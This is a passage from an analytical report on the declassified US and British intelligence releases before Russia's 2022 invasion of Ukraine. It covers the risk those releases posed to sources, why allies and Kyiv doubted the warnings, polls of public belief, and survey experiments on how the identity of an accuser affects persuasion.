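On this theory, the Americans had poor prospects of stopping the invasion itself. Putin was determined and had prepared for economic punishment. Biden wanted to keep the United States out of a war with Russia, so he could threaten sanctions and more weapons for Ukraine but would not threaten to attack. An army can also advance after its enemy has seen it. The plots were more vulnerable to publicity, because staging an explosion to blame on Ukraine depends on nobody expecting it. The theory therefore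 gives a better reason to publish the plots than to expect publicity to prevent the war.

### What a release can cost

Publishing intelligence can help expose its source because, as McLaughlin explained, once the other side understands what you know, it can work through the possible ways you learned it. Suppose that 200 Russian officials know about a plan for a staged film, 150 know that blood supplies are going to the border, and a few dozen know both. If the Americans publish both facts, a Russian investigator who suspects a single source can start with those few dozen and check which of them share an office, a telephone network or a courier. A third release may shorten the list further, even if each release looked harmless when the agencies cleared it.

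Dylan and Maguire warn that if Russia found a leak, it could leave the channel open and feed false information through it. McLaughlin said he knew of at least one case in which declassified intelligence passed on by the Americans later helped a country carry out a deception on the same issue. He said the country was not Russia but gave no further details, so outsiders cannot check the story. His wording also leaves open whether the Americans had published the material or delivered it privately, but a private message to an adversary carries the same risk.

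Governments have long tried to limit the danger by releasing the evidence that reveals least about their sources. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy released photographs taken by U-2 spy planes, which the Soviets already knew about. He did not reveal that the Americans and British were also relying on Oleg Penkovsky, an officer in Soviet military intelligence. The Soviets executed Penkovsky some months later. Harrington cites his case to show that human sources face much greater risks than cameras do, but does not claim that the photographs exposed him. The commercial satellite pictures in the December 2021 release served the same purpose as the U-2 photographs.

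Officials did not always keep to that caution over Ukraine. Huminski cites a report, based on four people familiar with the intelligence, that intercepted messages showed some Russian officials worrying that a large invasion would cost more than Putin realised. From that report, Moscow could learn that the Americans could read certain communications, and roughly whose they were. He also cites American officials who said their agencies had penetrated Russia's leadership, spy services and army at several levels. Careful wording in a press statement cannot protect a source if other officials describe the access to reporters.

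No reliable public account identifies a source that the United States or Britain lost because of the 2022 releases. Huminski had no doubt that Moscow had started hunting for the sources or would do so, but he reports no confirmed loss. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no source was lost, because Washington would not want to announce a loss and Russia might prefer to keep using a compromised channel. The war also changed how Russian forces communicated, which would make it hard to say why a particular source had gone quiet. However, on 22 February 2022, nearly three months after the first release, the Americans could still tell Kuleba which Russian units would attack and in what order, so Russia had evidently not cut off all their sources by then.

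Publishing intelligence can also distort the work of the government's own analysts. They normally inform policy but leave politicians to make it. Harrington warns that when publishing intelligence becomes part of the policy, analysts can shift, without anyone noticing, from looking for relevant information to looking for information that supports the policy. They learn which findings the White House likes to release, and may look harder for more of them.

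Britain had seen this happen over Iraq. The government wanted an unclassified document to argue for its policy, while the Joint Intelligence Committee was trying to give a neutral assessment. The Butler Report, an official review published in 2004, found that this strained the committee's normal standards. A later inquiry found that ministers' public statements had conveyed more certainty than the underlying assessments. Washington's rule that published claims must rest on high-confidence judgements was partly a response to Iraq, but such a rule helps only if analysts feel free to report low confidence. Lawfare, a website on national security law, describes an American administration that by 2026 was punishing analysts for unwelcome findings and a president who called contradictory intelligence "treason". Such an administration could follow the same release procedure and publish much less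 reliable claims.

Agencies may also respond by sharing less inside the government. Harrington expects that they would still brief the president but might withhold sensitive reports from mid-level officials, who do much of the policy work, for fear that the reports would end up in a newspaper.

A wrong warning makes the next one less credible. Clapper supported the Ukraine releases but thought the method would bring diminishing returns after one or two uses and could make the government look like the boy who cried wolf. According to RUSI, critics were already using that phrase to mock the American statements before the invasion. The problem is worse for warnings meant to prevent something, such as the one about the film, because a warning that works can look like a false alarm. Dylan and Maguire call this the "self-negating" risk of a forewarning. Published claims also tend to lose the caveats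 in the classified originals, so a judgement that analysts thought probable can look like a lie when it turns out wrong. Politicians may then blame the agencies, even if the agencies advised against publishing.

Exposure can also make a crisis harder to settle. A leader can abandon a secret operation without losing face, but may feel that he must defend it once it is public. Dylan and Maguire give the example of President Harry Truman, whose administration knew that Soviet pilots were fighting in the Korean War but chose not to say so, because public anger could have pushed the United States and the Soviet Union towards a direct war. They add that Singapore avoids naming Chinese influence operations for fear of economic punishment or worse.

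### Why they published anyway

Timing made it easier to disclose the intelligence on Ukraine. Biden heard the assessment in mid-October and the invasion came in late February, so officials had time to try private warnings first, look for commercial pictures and wait for the agencies to clear the wording. With only a few days' notice, they would have had to choose between a rushed release and none. The intelligence would also be of little use once the attack had happened, although the source that supplied it might remain valuable for years.

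Russia could not hide the build-up, which gave American intelligence sources some protection. When an official described tanks at a site that commercial satellites had photographed, Moscow could not tell whether he had relied on a spy satellite, an intercepted call or a picture that anyone could buy. Putin did keep his plans from many of his own field commanders, so the purpose of the troops stayed secret for most of the winter, even though their presence was public.

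The Americans' other great worry was their credibility after Iraq, and outside checks helped with this. Huminski mentions that independent analysts followed the troops using satellite pictures, soldiers' Telegram messages and even their dating app profiles.

The United States also gave up less by publishing Russian positions than Israel does when it publishes an enemy's. In 2011 Israeli officers gave The Washington Post a map of some 950 Hezbollah installations, many of which the air force would have bombed in a war, and critics inside the defence establishment asked how anyone could publish such hard-earned targets. Biden did not intend to bomb the Russian army, so no American attack depended on keeping Russian positions secret.

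Warnings about the plots had no such cover. Clapper thought open sources were unlikely to reveal a false-flag plan, so a warning about one pointed Moscow towards a secret source. The agencies hesitated to release their most sensitive material, and the White House understood why. It published the warnings anyway because it expected war within weeks and thought that exposing the plots early might deny Putin his excuse for invading.

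## Why did allied governments and Kyiv doubt accurate warnings?

By early 2022 the White House expected war within weeks, but most of the governments it had warned did not. When Haines briefed NATO's ambassadors in Brussels in mid-November 2021, those from Britain, Canada, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania agreed with her, according to Jones. Others thought that the Russian troops were on exercise, as Moscow claimed, that Russia was trying to frighten Ukraine, or that any attack would be small. When she met the allies' intelligence chiefs, some dismissed her warning outright and others feared that a strong NATO response could provoke an attack. Shpiro recalls in *Intelligence and the Ukraine War* that many experts outside government also argued, on political, economic and moral grounds, that Russia would not invade.

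### Britain, Canada and the Baltic states

Lawyers, Guns & Money's *The Road to War* (2022) quotes a Washington Post reconstruction of the allied discussions, in which an official from London stood up, gestured towards Haines and said, "She's right." Britain had its own sources and had seen most of the American intelligence through the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement that also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Admiral Sir Tony Radakin, who became head of the British armed forces in early November 2021, told Freedman and Freedman (2026), in *When Russia attacked, it felt like a political tsunami*, that "extraordinary intelligence" had made the British very confident that Russia would invade.

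Even so, British ministers had not decided how to respond. Radakin recalls that about five days before the invasion Boris Johnson met a small group of ministers and asked for a paper on two options, supporting Ukraine or looking the other way. The argument against support was that Ukraine would always matter more to Russia than to Britain, and that involvement would harm Britain, mostly economically. The ministers made no decision at that meeting. On the morning of the attack, Johnson declared his full support for Ukraine before he sat down at the emergency meeting.

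Estonia's foreign intelligence service published its own warning in its annual report, which *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) quotes. The service counted more than 150,000 Russian troops and judged that they would be ready for a full-scale operation from the second half of February, after which "only a political decision is required". Its forecast of when the army would be ready was very good, but the quoted passage does not predict whether Putin would use it. By the eve of the invasion, Prime Minister Kaja Kallas had no doubt. In The Washington Post's *Leaders recall dismay, fury on first day of war in Ukraine*, she remembers telling her ministers to keep their phones on because the war was going to start.

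The Baltic states were "always nervous" about Russian intentions, according to a passage of the Post's reconstruction reproduced on the bookmarking site Seenthis. That makes it hard to tell whether their acceptance of the American warning reflected good judgement, since a government that habitually expects the worst of Russia would have been right in 2022 even without good evidence.

### France, Germany and Poland

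As Ambassador de Poncins said, France agreed with the Americans about the troops but disagreed about "what was in Putin's head". General Jacques Langlade de Montgros, who later took over French military intelligence, said the service had followed the build-up clearly since Russia's Zapad exercises of 2021. Its analysts were unsure when and how an attack would come, and thought Russia would wait for better weather. General Thierry Burkhard, chief of the French defence staff, said an invasion had been "part of the options", but his services believed that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other ways to get what it wanted.

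Gustafson and his co-authors report that allied intelligence persuaded the French service only on the evening before the attack. The Taipei Times found that Paris and Berlin by then accepted that Russia might take some military action, but still rejected the idea of a full-scale invasion aimed at Kyiv. De Poncins learned of the attack when Russian missiles woke him. France's head of military intelligence, General Eric Vidaud, lost his post in March 2022, and sources told reporters that his briefings on the threat had been "insufficient".

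Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January that Russia was prepared to attack but had "not yet made" the decision, and that thousands of scenarios remained open. Sullivan had also said in December that Putin had not yet decided, and Gustafson and colleagues find that this remained the dominant view in Washington into January. German and American intelligence differed mainly over how likely Putin was to decide to attack. Kahl reportedly told Burns shortly before the attack that it would not happen. Kahl flew to Kyiv on the evening of 23 February, turned down a place in the midnight convoy that evacuated the remaining German diplomats, and left the next day with the help of Polish intelligence. He later said he had known the dangers and had gone at the Ukrainian government's request.

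Sceptics also had a recent precedent. In April 2021 American intelligence suggested that Putin might use a speech on the 21st to make the case for military action in Ukraine. Biden telephoned him and proposed a summit, the speech was much milder than expected, and a day later Russia announced the end of its exercises near the border. After this, observers could reasonably have seen the autumn build-up as another attempt to win concessions.

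Poland's doubts are harder to explain by trust in Moscow, since it had long taken a hard line on Russia. Its intelligence service knew Belarus well, and Piotr Krawczyk, then its head, said the Russian troops there, who were supposed to take Kyiv, were mostly new recruits who lacked ammunition, fuel, leadership and training. The Poles concluded that this force was there to draw Ukrainian troops away from a limited attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where Russian proxies had been fighting since 2014. They changed their minds in the last two weeks before the invasion, partly because of new intelligence about the same troops. On 23 February Warsaw sent its ambassador in Kyiv a telegram saying that the invasion would start that night.

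### Kyiv

American and British officials repeatedly warned Zelensky's government. In early November two of the Americans who had gone to Moscow with Burns flew on to Kyiv and briefed two senior Ukrainian officials, who looked sceptical. Later that month the British defence secretary, Ben Wallace, told Zelensky that an invasion was a matter of "when", not "if". Burns came on 12 January 2022 and described the plan to seize Hostomel airport and then the capital. The following week Zelensky recorded a video telling Ukrainians not to listen to people who predicted war and saying they would be grilling meat in the summer.

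Zelensky feared that public talk of war would start a panic, wreck the economy and bring down the state without Russia sending in any troops, and he suspected that Putin wanted this. His economic fear had some basis. In January he told Biden to "calm down the messaging" because it was causing panic in the markets, and estimates put the cost to Ukraine at more than $15 billion. He also worried that a full mobilisation would let Putin claim that Ukraine was provoking a fight.

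Fear of panic explains Zelensky's public statements well, but he seems to have doubted the warnings in private too. In the second week of February, Ukraine's border guards intercepted a message in which the commander of a Chechen unit in Belarus told Ramzan Kadyrov, the Kremlin-backed leader of Chechnya, that his men would soon be in Kyiv. A well-informed source told the Taipei Times that Zelensky heard the recording and remained unconvinced. His wife had not packed an emergency suitcase when the missile strikes began.

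The officials around Zelensky also had reasons to doubt the warnings. Ukraine had been fighting in the Donbas for eight years, and its planners expected a bigger version of the same war. They thought the ground north of Kyiv was bad for an offensive and the Russians there were a diversion. As a result, the attackers had a twelve-to-one advantage in the north in the opening stages. Andriy Yermak, Zelensky's chief of staff, believed Moscow preferred deniable operations to open war. He spoke often to Dmitry Kozak, Putin's deputy chief of staff. Kozak dismissed the idea of an invasion, probably in good faith, because Putin had kept it from him too. A source close to Kozak said he only grasped what was coming on 21 February.

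American behaviour was confusing. On 3 November, the day after Blinken privately warned Zelensky in Glasgow, Milley said publicly that an invasion was not imminent. When Foreign Minister Kuleba pressed American officials for details later that month, they gave him none. Zelensky also reasoned that if the danger was so urgent, Washington would already have sent better weapons. When his defence minister, Oleksiy Reznikov, asked for them, the Pentagon firmly refused. Reznikov later compared Ukraine to a neighbour with three days to live, who would get pity but no expensive medicine. The Americans held back weapons partly because they expected Ukraine to lose, but the Ukrainians took the shortage as a sign that the Americans didn't really expect a war.

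European and Ukrainian doubts reinforced each other, and each side cited the other's view as if the other had reached it independently. A senior Ukrainian official said the French and Germans told Zelensky that the warnings were "all nonsense". In November Zelensky had secretly sent a security official to a European capital to say that the war scare was fake and that Washington was using it to gain leverage over Russia. Sceptics at NATO, meanwhile, pointed out that even Ukraine had doubts.

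Kyiv was probably better prepared than it looked from abroad. Radakin says Wallace sent a junior minister, James Heappey, to Kyiv with orders not to return without Ukraine's defence plans, and Heappey came back with something closer to "crayon drawings". The British later learned that the Ukrainians had been hiding their real plans even from them. Ukrainian military intelligence had rented safe houses and withdrawn large sums of cash under cover of a training exercise. But the army's commander, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, could not legally move large forces without martial law, and Ukraine's security council refused it on 22 February, two days before the attack.

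Ukrainians still disagree about whether the lack of preparation did harm. Zaluzhnyi says it badly hurt the country and that martial law should have come in January or early February. He may one day run for president against Zelensky, so he has an interest in saying so. A general in military intelligence thinks a public alarm would have sent millions fleeing and Ukraine would probably have fallen.

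### Iraq and the missing sources

Many officials blame the doubts on the false American and British claims about weapons in Iraq in 2003. One European foreign minister, who asked the Taipei Times not to name the country, recalled telling Blinken about remembering 2003 and having believed the Americans then. John Foreman, the British defence attaché in Moscow, met other NATO attachés every fortnight and tried with an American colleague to convince them, mostly without success. He called their reluctance "definitely a legacy of Iraq". Tooze describes the memory of that war as a shadow over the Ukraine crisis, and Bayoumi makes a similar argument in the opinion piece *America lied about the Iraq war. Then they weren’t believed about Ukraine*. The Post's reconstruction adds more recent reasons for distrust. Washington had just overestimated how long the Afghan government would survive, and a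 passage reposted by Energy Bulletin mentions President Trump's four years of trying to undermine NATO.

There is plenty of testimony that the memory of Iraq caused doubt, but it doesn't explain very well which governments doubted. Britain had made the false claims about Iraq alongside the United States, yet it believed the warning about Ukraine. Poland sent troops to Iraq in 2003, but the doubts Krawczyk describes were about recruits in Belarus. French analysts accepted the facts about the Russian army and gave military reasons for rejecting the conclusion. Officials who misjudged Putin also had a motive to cite Iraq, because doing so shifts part of the blame to Washington. Foreman had no such motive, and his testimony is the best evidence that the memory of Iraq contributed to the doubt.

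Distrust mattered most when the allies could not check a claim. The Americans and British withheld the raw intercepts and the nature of the human sources, which were essential to judging Putin's plans. This especially frustrated the French and Germans. The unnamed foreign minister summarised the message as "You have to take our word for it". Sullivan disagrees that secrecy was the obstacle. He says the evidence was overwhelming and that the Americans held back nothing that would have made all the difference.

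Neither source is neutral, and the pattern across countries gives each a little support. Britain and Canada, both Five Eyes members, accepted the assessment, so better access may have helped. But the Baltic states, which are not members, also accepted it, and Zelensky heard an intercept and was not persuaded. Poland is the clearest case of a government that changed its mind because of new evidence. That evidence concerned its main reason for doubt, the weak troops in Belarus. This is only one case, but it suggests that allies may need an answer to their particular objection more than they need to see all the intelligence.

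Wrong dates also added to the doubt. Officials had thought an attack on 20 January likely, before the missed forecast for mid-February. Kahl later called the British and American services "a little more courageous" than his own and noted that they had been wrong about the timing before. The missed dates can explain why some doubts lasted into late February, but not why NATO ambassadors were sceptical in November.

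Germany and France also had reasons to hope the warning was wrong. Europe depended on Russian energy, and President Macron and Chancellor Olaf Scholz were both trying to talk Putin out of an attack. In February, after six hours in the Kremlin, Macron announced that he had "secured an assurance" that Russia would not escalate. However, there is little direct evidence that these interests biased intelligence analysts, and Britain, which endorsed the warning, also faced economic losses.

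### Capability, intent and the expected fall of Kyiv

A British defence intelligence official thought the French and Germans started by asking "Why would he?" while the British asked "Why wouldn't he?" The French and Germans had a serious argument, which was that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had. According to Russian estimates that a Western service obtained, Moscow expected only 10 per cent of Ukrainians to fight, but that was still about 4 million people, or more than 20 for every soldier in the American forecast of 175,000 troops. French and German officials were already making this argument in November 2021, so they did not invent it afterwards as an excuse.

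But a hopeless plan deters a leader only if he knows it is hopeless. Krawczyk says the Poles assumed that Russia's intelligence services would tell Putin that Ukrainians would not welcome his soldiers. Either they didn't, or he didn't listen. Putin had kept his planning circle tiny and had not let people who knew Ukraine criticise the plan rigorously. Gustafson and colleagues call the French mistake "mirror imaging", assuming that an adversary weighs costs and risks as you would.

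Nobody doubted that Russia had the troops to attack. The governments disagreed about whether Russia could win and whether Putin would order the attack anyway. The sceptics were more accurate about Russia's chances of winning, and the Americans were more accurate about Putin's intentions. Europeans who expected an invasion to fail concluded that Putin would not order one. The Americans trusted Russia's own reports of its strength, which misled them about the fighting but probably helped them understand why Putin thought he could succeed.

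Haines says the Americans thought Russia would take Kyiv "in a couple of weeks" and that the Ukrainians would then regroup. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalls hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days. The British and Americans were preparing to help partisans fight an occupation, with the Ukrainian government in exile or confined to the west of the country. American officials told journalists that an invasion might kill 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers. By August 2023, after eighteen months of war, American officials privately estimated that 120,000 had died.

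Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, the director of the US Defense Intelligence Agency, admitted that he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and called this "a bad assessment". Gustafson and colleagues suggest that analysts were overcorrecting after Afghanistan, where they had overestimated an ally's resilience. Michael Kofman, an analyst at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks this is only half of the explanation, and that the other half is that Russia fought in a way few people had anticipated. Russian commanders expected to control most of Ukraine within days, so they left the power supply and mobile networks intact for the occupation, and Ukraine's defenders used both to organise.

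The European services have cited this American mistake in their own defence ever since. One of their officials said they had not believed in an invasion because the idea of walking into Kyiv and installing a puppet government was "completely insane", and that it had indeed turned out to be insane. He was right about Kyiv, but policymakers needed to know whether there would be a war, and services that expected Russia to fail had wrongly told them there would not.

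### Planning without agreement

After Milley, Haines and Burns telephoned their counterparts with more classified information, the Americans and the doubting allies agreed in late 2021 to start planning while still disagreeing. Jones's source here is Graff's *‘Something Was Badly Wrong’*, an oral history for which Politico's reporters interviewed more than 30 officials who took part in the American and allied response, so the people describing the agreement are often those who wanted it to work.

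Haines remembers Biden saying that the allies only had to see an invasion as "a plausible possibility", because that would let planning start. A sceptic such as Burkhard, who already counted invasion among Russia's options, could accept this without changing his mind or giving up on diplomacy. On 7 December Biden spoke to Putin by video for two hours, partly to show France and Germany that Washington was looking for a peaceful way out. He warned Putin that an invasion would bring severe economic punishment.

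The allies would have lost only some weeks of planning to a false alarm, but Ukraine risked more. Most of its useful preparations, such as martial law, mobilisation and moving brigades, would have been visible to the public, and Zelensky feared they might cause panic. If he had taken these steps, he would have faced much of the resulting harm even if the Americans turned out to be wrong.

Kahl's trip to Kyiv shows that the bargain did not convince the doubters, but it did let governments prepare while they were still arguing. By mid-February, many European countries had cut their embassies in Kyiv to a skeleton staff and drawn up evacuation plans.

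### What European services say they learned

Four years later, a European intelligence official told the Taipei Times of being furious about the failure and pushing internally for an inquiry. The official said the whole purpose of an intelligence service is to predict the next war, and "we completely messed it up". A German official said the main lesson was to work with worst-case scenarios much more than before. Recent European military exercises have rehearsed keeping order after huge attacks on power and communications, and Canada has begun modelling its response to an American invasion for the first time in a century. American officials say many partner services came to respect the CIA more and wanted closer cooperation, though the newspaper doubts whether this has survived Trump's return to office.

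Huw Dylan, an intelligence historian, traces the failure to analysts' long-standing reluctance to predict a dramatic break with the past. Scepticism is safer for their careers, because they have more to answer for if they forecast something enormous and it doesn't happen. Working through worst cases could help, since it lets analysts describe a disaster without having to predict it.

So far, most of the evidence for a change comes from a few officials, many of them unnamed, describing their own services. The change could also cause new errors. American analysts who had been too optimistic about Afghanistan became too pessimistic about Ukraine within months, and European analysts who wrongly doubted that Russia would invade may now take a bluff too seriously.

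## What did publics believe, and what does opinion research show?

In late January 2022, while the French and German intelligence services still doubted that Putin would attack Ukraine, just over half of the people polled in both countries thought he probably would. *The crisis of European security* (2022), published by the think-tank the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), reports the results of its online poll of 5,529 people in seven EU countries between 21 and 30 January. In Poland, 73 per cent thought it likely that Russia would invade Ukraine again in 2022, compared with 64 per cent in Romania, 55 in Sweden, 52 in Germany and 51 in both France and Italy. Finland, at 44 per cent, was the only country without a majority.

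ECFR contrasts this consensus with the common picture of divided European governments. But the contrast is weaker than it looks, because the survey asked about Russia invading "again", which would have covered both a new attack in the Donbas and a march on Kyiv. The Polish intelligence service expected a limited attack in the Donbas at the time, so a Pole who answered "likely" may have agreed with it completely. The survey also left out Britain, Canada and the three Baltic states, whose governments had backed Haines at NATO in November, so it cannot show whether people there were more convinced than people elsewhere.

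The ECFR survey also cannot show whether the American and British releases persuaded anyone. The interviews overlapped with the British statement about Murayev and the report about blood supplies, but ECFR had no earlier answers to the same question for comparison.

Expecting a war did not make people willing to accept risks to prevent one. Poland was the only country surveyed where most respondents thought defending Ukraine was worth the risk of a recession, higher energy prices, cyberattacks, refugees and Russian military action. In Germany, France, Italy and Finland, more people thought defending Ukraine was not worth the risk of a recession than thought it was.

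### The United States

On 24 January the polling company YouGov (2022) asked 4,428 American adults, "Do you think Russia will invade Ukraine?" Of these, 47 per cent said yes and 38 per cent were unsure. When YouGov asked 1,500 US citizens the same question between 12 and 15 February, 45 per cent said yes, 16 per cent said no and 39 per cent were not sure. Between the two polls, American officials had described the blood supplies and the planned film, and had warned that an invasion could come before the end of the Olympics, but the public's expectations did not measurably change.

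The number then rose. Between 19 and 22 February, YouGov found that 53 per cent expected an invasion. Biden had just said he was convinced that Putin had decided to attack, but an explosion had also hit Donetsk, and Putin recognised the two separatist regions as independent while the interviews were under way. The poll cannot separate the effect of Biden's words from the effect of these events. Even then, only about 24 per cent of the whole sample expected the attack within a week, which is when it came. (YouGov put that question only to people who already expected an invasion within a month.)

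Support for action barely moved between the two February polls. The share who thought sanctions on Russia were a good idea rose from 53 to 57 per cent, and the share in favour of sending weapons to Ukraine rose from 40 to 41 per cent. Each poll has a margin of error of about three points, so these changes may be noise.

The wording of the question affected the answers more than three weeks of disclosures did. *Daily Survey* (2022), a poll of 1,000 Americans taken between 24 and 26 January, asked how likely Russia was to invade Ukraine "at some point in the next two years". An invasion was very or fairly likely according to 62 per cent, 15 points more than had answered yes to the different question asked on 24 January. The longer period and a softer word than "will" made it easier to agree.

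### Ukraine

Ukrainians had more at stake, and their government was telling them to stay calm. According to DW, Kyiv said in January that the threat was real but that it did not expect an invasion in the near future. Interfax-Ukraine's *Nearly half of Ukrainians perceive Russian military buildup on border* (2022) reports two telephone polls by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology (KIIS), which asked whether the Russian troops posed a real threat of invasion that winter or spring. Ukrainians were almost evenly split in December, and still were after five weeks of American and British warnings.

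Three more polls followed in February. Democratic Initiatives Foundation's *No to Russia's Aggression* (2022) asked about the threat of "full-scale aggression". Interfax's *Over 60% of Ukrainians do not believe in Russian invasion* reports a poll by the Gorshenin Institute, a Ukrainian research organisation, on whether a large-scale invasion would happen. Rating Group's *Dynamics of military threat assessment (February 16-17, 2022)* (2022) asked how likely such an invasion was.

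| Dates | Pollster | Saw a serious threat or expected an invasion | Saw little or no threat, or expected no invasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13–16 December 2021 | KIIS, in Interfax-Ukraine | 49% saw a real threat | 41% saw none |
| 20–21 January 2022 | KIIS (1,205 people), in Interfax-Ukraine | 48% saw a real threat | 39% saw none |
| 1–12 February | Democratic Initiatives Foundation (2,001 people) | 39% called it very likely or inevitable | 33% called it possible but not great; 7% saw no threat |
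| 2–14 February | Gorshenin Institute, in Interfax | 20% thought it would happen | 63% thought it would not |
| 16–17 February | Rating Group (1,722 people) | 19% rated the probability high, 33% medium | 20% rated it low; 25% saw no threat |

A writer could use this table to claim that half of Ukrainians expected the war or that only a fifth did. The two polls from early February, taken almost at the same time, differ by 19 points, most likely because one asked about a threat and the other asked for a prediction. People can consider a threat serious and still not expect it to be carried out.

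Rating Group's figure of 19 per cent, a week before the invasion, was down from 28 per cent a few days earlier. Sullivan had warned on 11 February that an attack could come any day, but none had come, and Russia was claiming to withdraw troops. Either could have reassured people, but the fall is what one would expect if a warning loses force each day it does not come true.

Ukrainians near the Russian border worried least. In Rating Group's poll, 42 per cent of people in the east saw no threat at all, against 14 per cent in the west. Politics probably explains some of this, because a third of the voters of the Opposition Platform — For Life party also saw no threat, and they mostly blamed Kyiv and Washington for the tension. Only 12 per cent of Ukrainians thought an attack from Belarus very likely, according to Democratic Initiatives Foundation, and 14 per cent did in the central region,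 which includes Kyiv. Ukraine's military planners and the Polish intelligence service had also underestimated the threat from the troops in the north.

Ukrainians judged their own resistance better than the experts did. While American agencies expected Kyiv to fall quickly, 64 per cent of Ukrainians told Rating Group that their country could repel an invasion. In the Democratic Initiatives poll, 22 per cent said they would fight, in the armed forces or as volunteers, and another 25 per cent said they would help in other ways. Moscow expected 10 per cent to fight. People often say they would fight and then do not, so an analyst could reasonably have discounted these answers. Still, they were public two days before the invasion, and they correctly suggested that Ukrainians would resist.

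Ukrainians have since become much more critical of their government's preparations. In May 2022, 52 per cent told KIIS that the preparations had been insufficient. By February 2025 the figure was 81 per cent, according to Komersant Ukrainian's *The vast majority of Ukrainians believe that preparations for the invasion are* (2025), and a more recent KIIS poll reported in *78% of Ukrainians believe that country was not ready* shows little change. Many of these critics must themselves have doubted in early 2022 that Russia would invade.

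### The reporter who asked for evidence

Polls about the invasion do not show whether people believed the more specific claims, such as the one about the staged film. Journalists had doubts. At the State Department briefing on 3 February, Matt Lee of the Associated Press repeatedly asked Ned Price what evidence he had. Price said he had already given it, meaning his own statement, and that the government would "declassify information only when we're confident in that information". According to Just Security, Price ended the exchange by telling Lee that it was up to him if he would rather "find solace in information that the Russians are putting out".

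The same essay calls the campaign "faux transparency". On the day of the invasion, Biden said his government had been transparent and had shared declassified evidence of Russia's plans. This was partly true for the troops, because officials had sometimes released satellite pictures. But officials had released only conclusions about the plots, so the public had to trust the government just as it would have without the campaign.

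Just Security also argues that unsupported claims make it easy for Putin to dismiss his accusers, since he can point to earlier claims that collapsed. One example, less familiar than Iraq, is "Operation Horseshoe", an alleged Yugoslav plan to drive out Kosovo's Albanian population. German intelligence published evidence of the plan in 1999, during NATO's war over Kosovo, but the allegation later turned out to be largely unfounded. The essay also complains that sceptical reporters were treated with scorn in 2022, and that Price had offered Lee a false choice between believing Washington blindly and siding with Putin.

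Officials replied that showing more would expose sources and methods. This is a strong reply in the case of the film, since probably few Russians knew of the plan. But without releasing the evidence, officials could have said whether the film already existed or was only an idea, and how confident the agencies were about each part of the claim. The vagueness confused even careful readers. Just Security's essay describes the video as something Russia "had produced", whereas Price had called it only an option.

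The essay proposes that governments back up their disclosures with open-source evidence whenever they can, which would put no secret source at risk. Open-source researchers such as the group Bellingcat exposed several Russian fabrications that winter. Such evidence would work well for claims about troops, and about fake videos once Russia had posted them. It would not have helped Price, because no outsider could examine a film that Russia had not released. The essay acknowledges that open sources can be forged too, and that the secret briefings for allies probably helped build the coalition against Moscow.

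### Experiments on who makes the accusation

Unlike a poll, an experiment can isolate the effect of a statement, because researchers decide at random who sees it. *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States* (Chaudoin and Lim, 2025) reports such an experiment, run in October 2024 with 6,742 people in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. None of these countries has joined the sanctions on Russia, and an accuser most needs to win the support of countries like them.

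All respondents read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group read nothing more, a second also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes, and a third read the same sentence with the International Criminal Court (ICC) as the accuser. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

The group that read no accusation gave an average of 68.7. The American accusation lowered the average by 2.1 points, a small drop but unlikely to be due to chance. The ICC's accusation lowered it by only 0.3. The accusations also changed trust in the accusers, which fell by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale for the United States and rose by about 1.8 for the ICC.

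Chaudoin and Lim explain the backlash with a simple model of how people update their beliefs. Let *p* be the probability that someone gives to Russian guilt beforehand, and *a* the probability that she thinks the accuser gets such things right. After hearing "guilty", her new estimate should be:

*pa* / (*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*))

If she thinks guilt is 20 per cent likely and expects the accuser to be right seven times in ten, an accusation raises her estimate to about 37 per cent. If she starts at 80 per cent but expects the accuser to be right only three times in ten, her estimate falls to about 63 per cent. If she expects the accuser to be right half the time, it does not change. The model therefore predicts that an accusation will raise belief most among doubters who trust the accuser, and lower it most among people who already believe the charge but distrust the accuser.

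The ICC results fit the model fairly well. The court's accusation raised belief by 2.8 points among trusting doubters and lowered it by 3.0 points among distrustful believers. Either change alone could be chance, but the difference between them probably is not. The American results fit only half of the model. The US accusation lowered belief by 4.4 points among distrustful believers, as predicted, but did not raise it among doubters who trusted the United States. Trust in the United States averaged only 36 out of 100 in Turkey and was lower than trust in the ICC in all four countries, but that does not explain why the US accusation also failed with people who did trust the country. Chaudoin and Lim suggest, but did not test, that an accusation from a court implies that somebody has weighed the evidence.

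The paper's introduction says the American accusation lowered support for measures such as sanctions, but the overall falls were less than a tenth of a point on a five-point scale, too small to distinguish from chance. Support for sanctions clearly fell only among distrustful believers, by about 0.2 points.

Chaudoin and Lim advise governments to make their accusations through international organisations. That seems sensible, though their evidence comes from a legal charge about past conduct, made after more than two years of war coverage. The American releases of 2021–22 were forecasts, and some included photographs or previously unknown details. New information might persuade people whom an accusation alone would only irritate.

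*Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) reports two survey experiments, on nationally representative samples, about what it calls quasi-secrecy, in which officials selectively reveal a secret without giving their names. People were more supportive of their government's covert action when the message came from anonymous officials than when it came from named ones. The effect did not depend on party. People seem to have taken the anonymous message as a sign that the operation was succeeding. This may help explain why governments like to brief anonymously, but Germans or Indians judging an American claim about Russia are in a different position from citizens judging their own government's covert action.

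Neither study showed people actual declassified intelligence. A direct test would give one group an agency's conclusion alone, another the conclusion with a satellite photograph, and a third the conclusion with the agency's doubts included, then compare how many in each group believed it.

### Trust in the agencies

Americans' trust in their own intelligence agencies was lukewarm at the height of the campaign. A survey of 1,289 adults taken between 18 and 21 February 2022 found that 23 per cent had a great deal of confidence in the agencies, 52 per cent had some and 24 per cent had hardly any (Merchant and Fingerhut, 2022, *Majority in U.S. oppose major role in Russia-Ukraine conflict, says AP-NORC poll*). Merchant and Fingerhut call this widespread scepticism, but three-quarters had at least some confidence. More than four in ten had a great deal of confidence in the armed forces (AP-NORC,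 2022).

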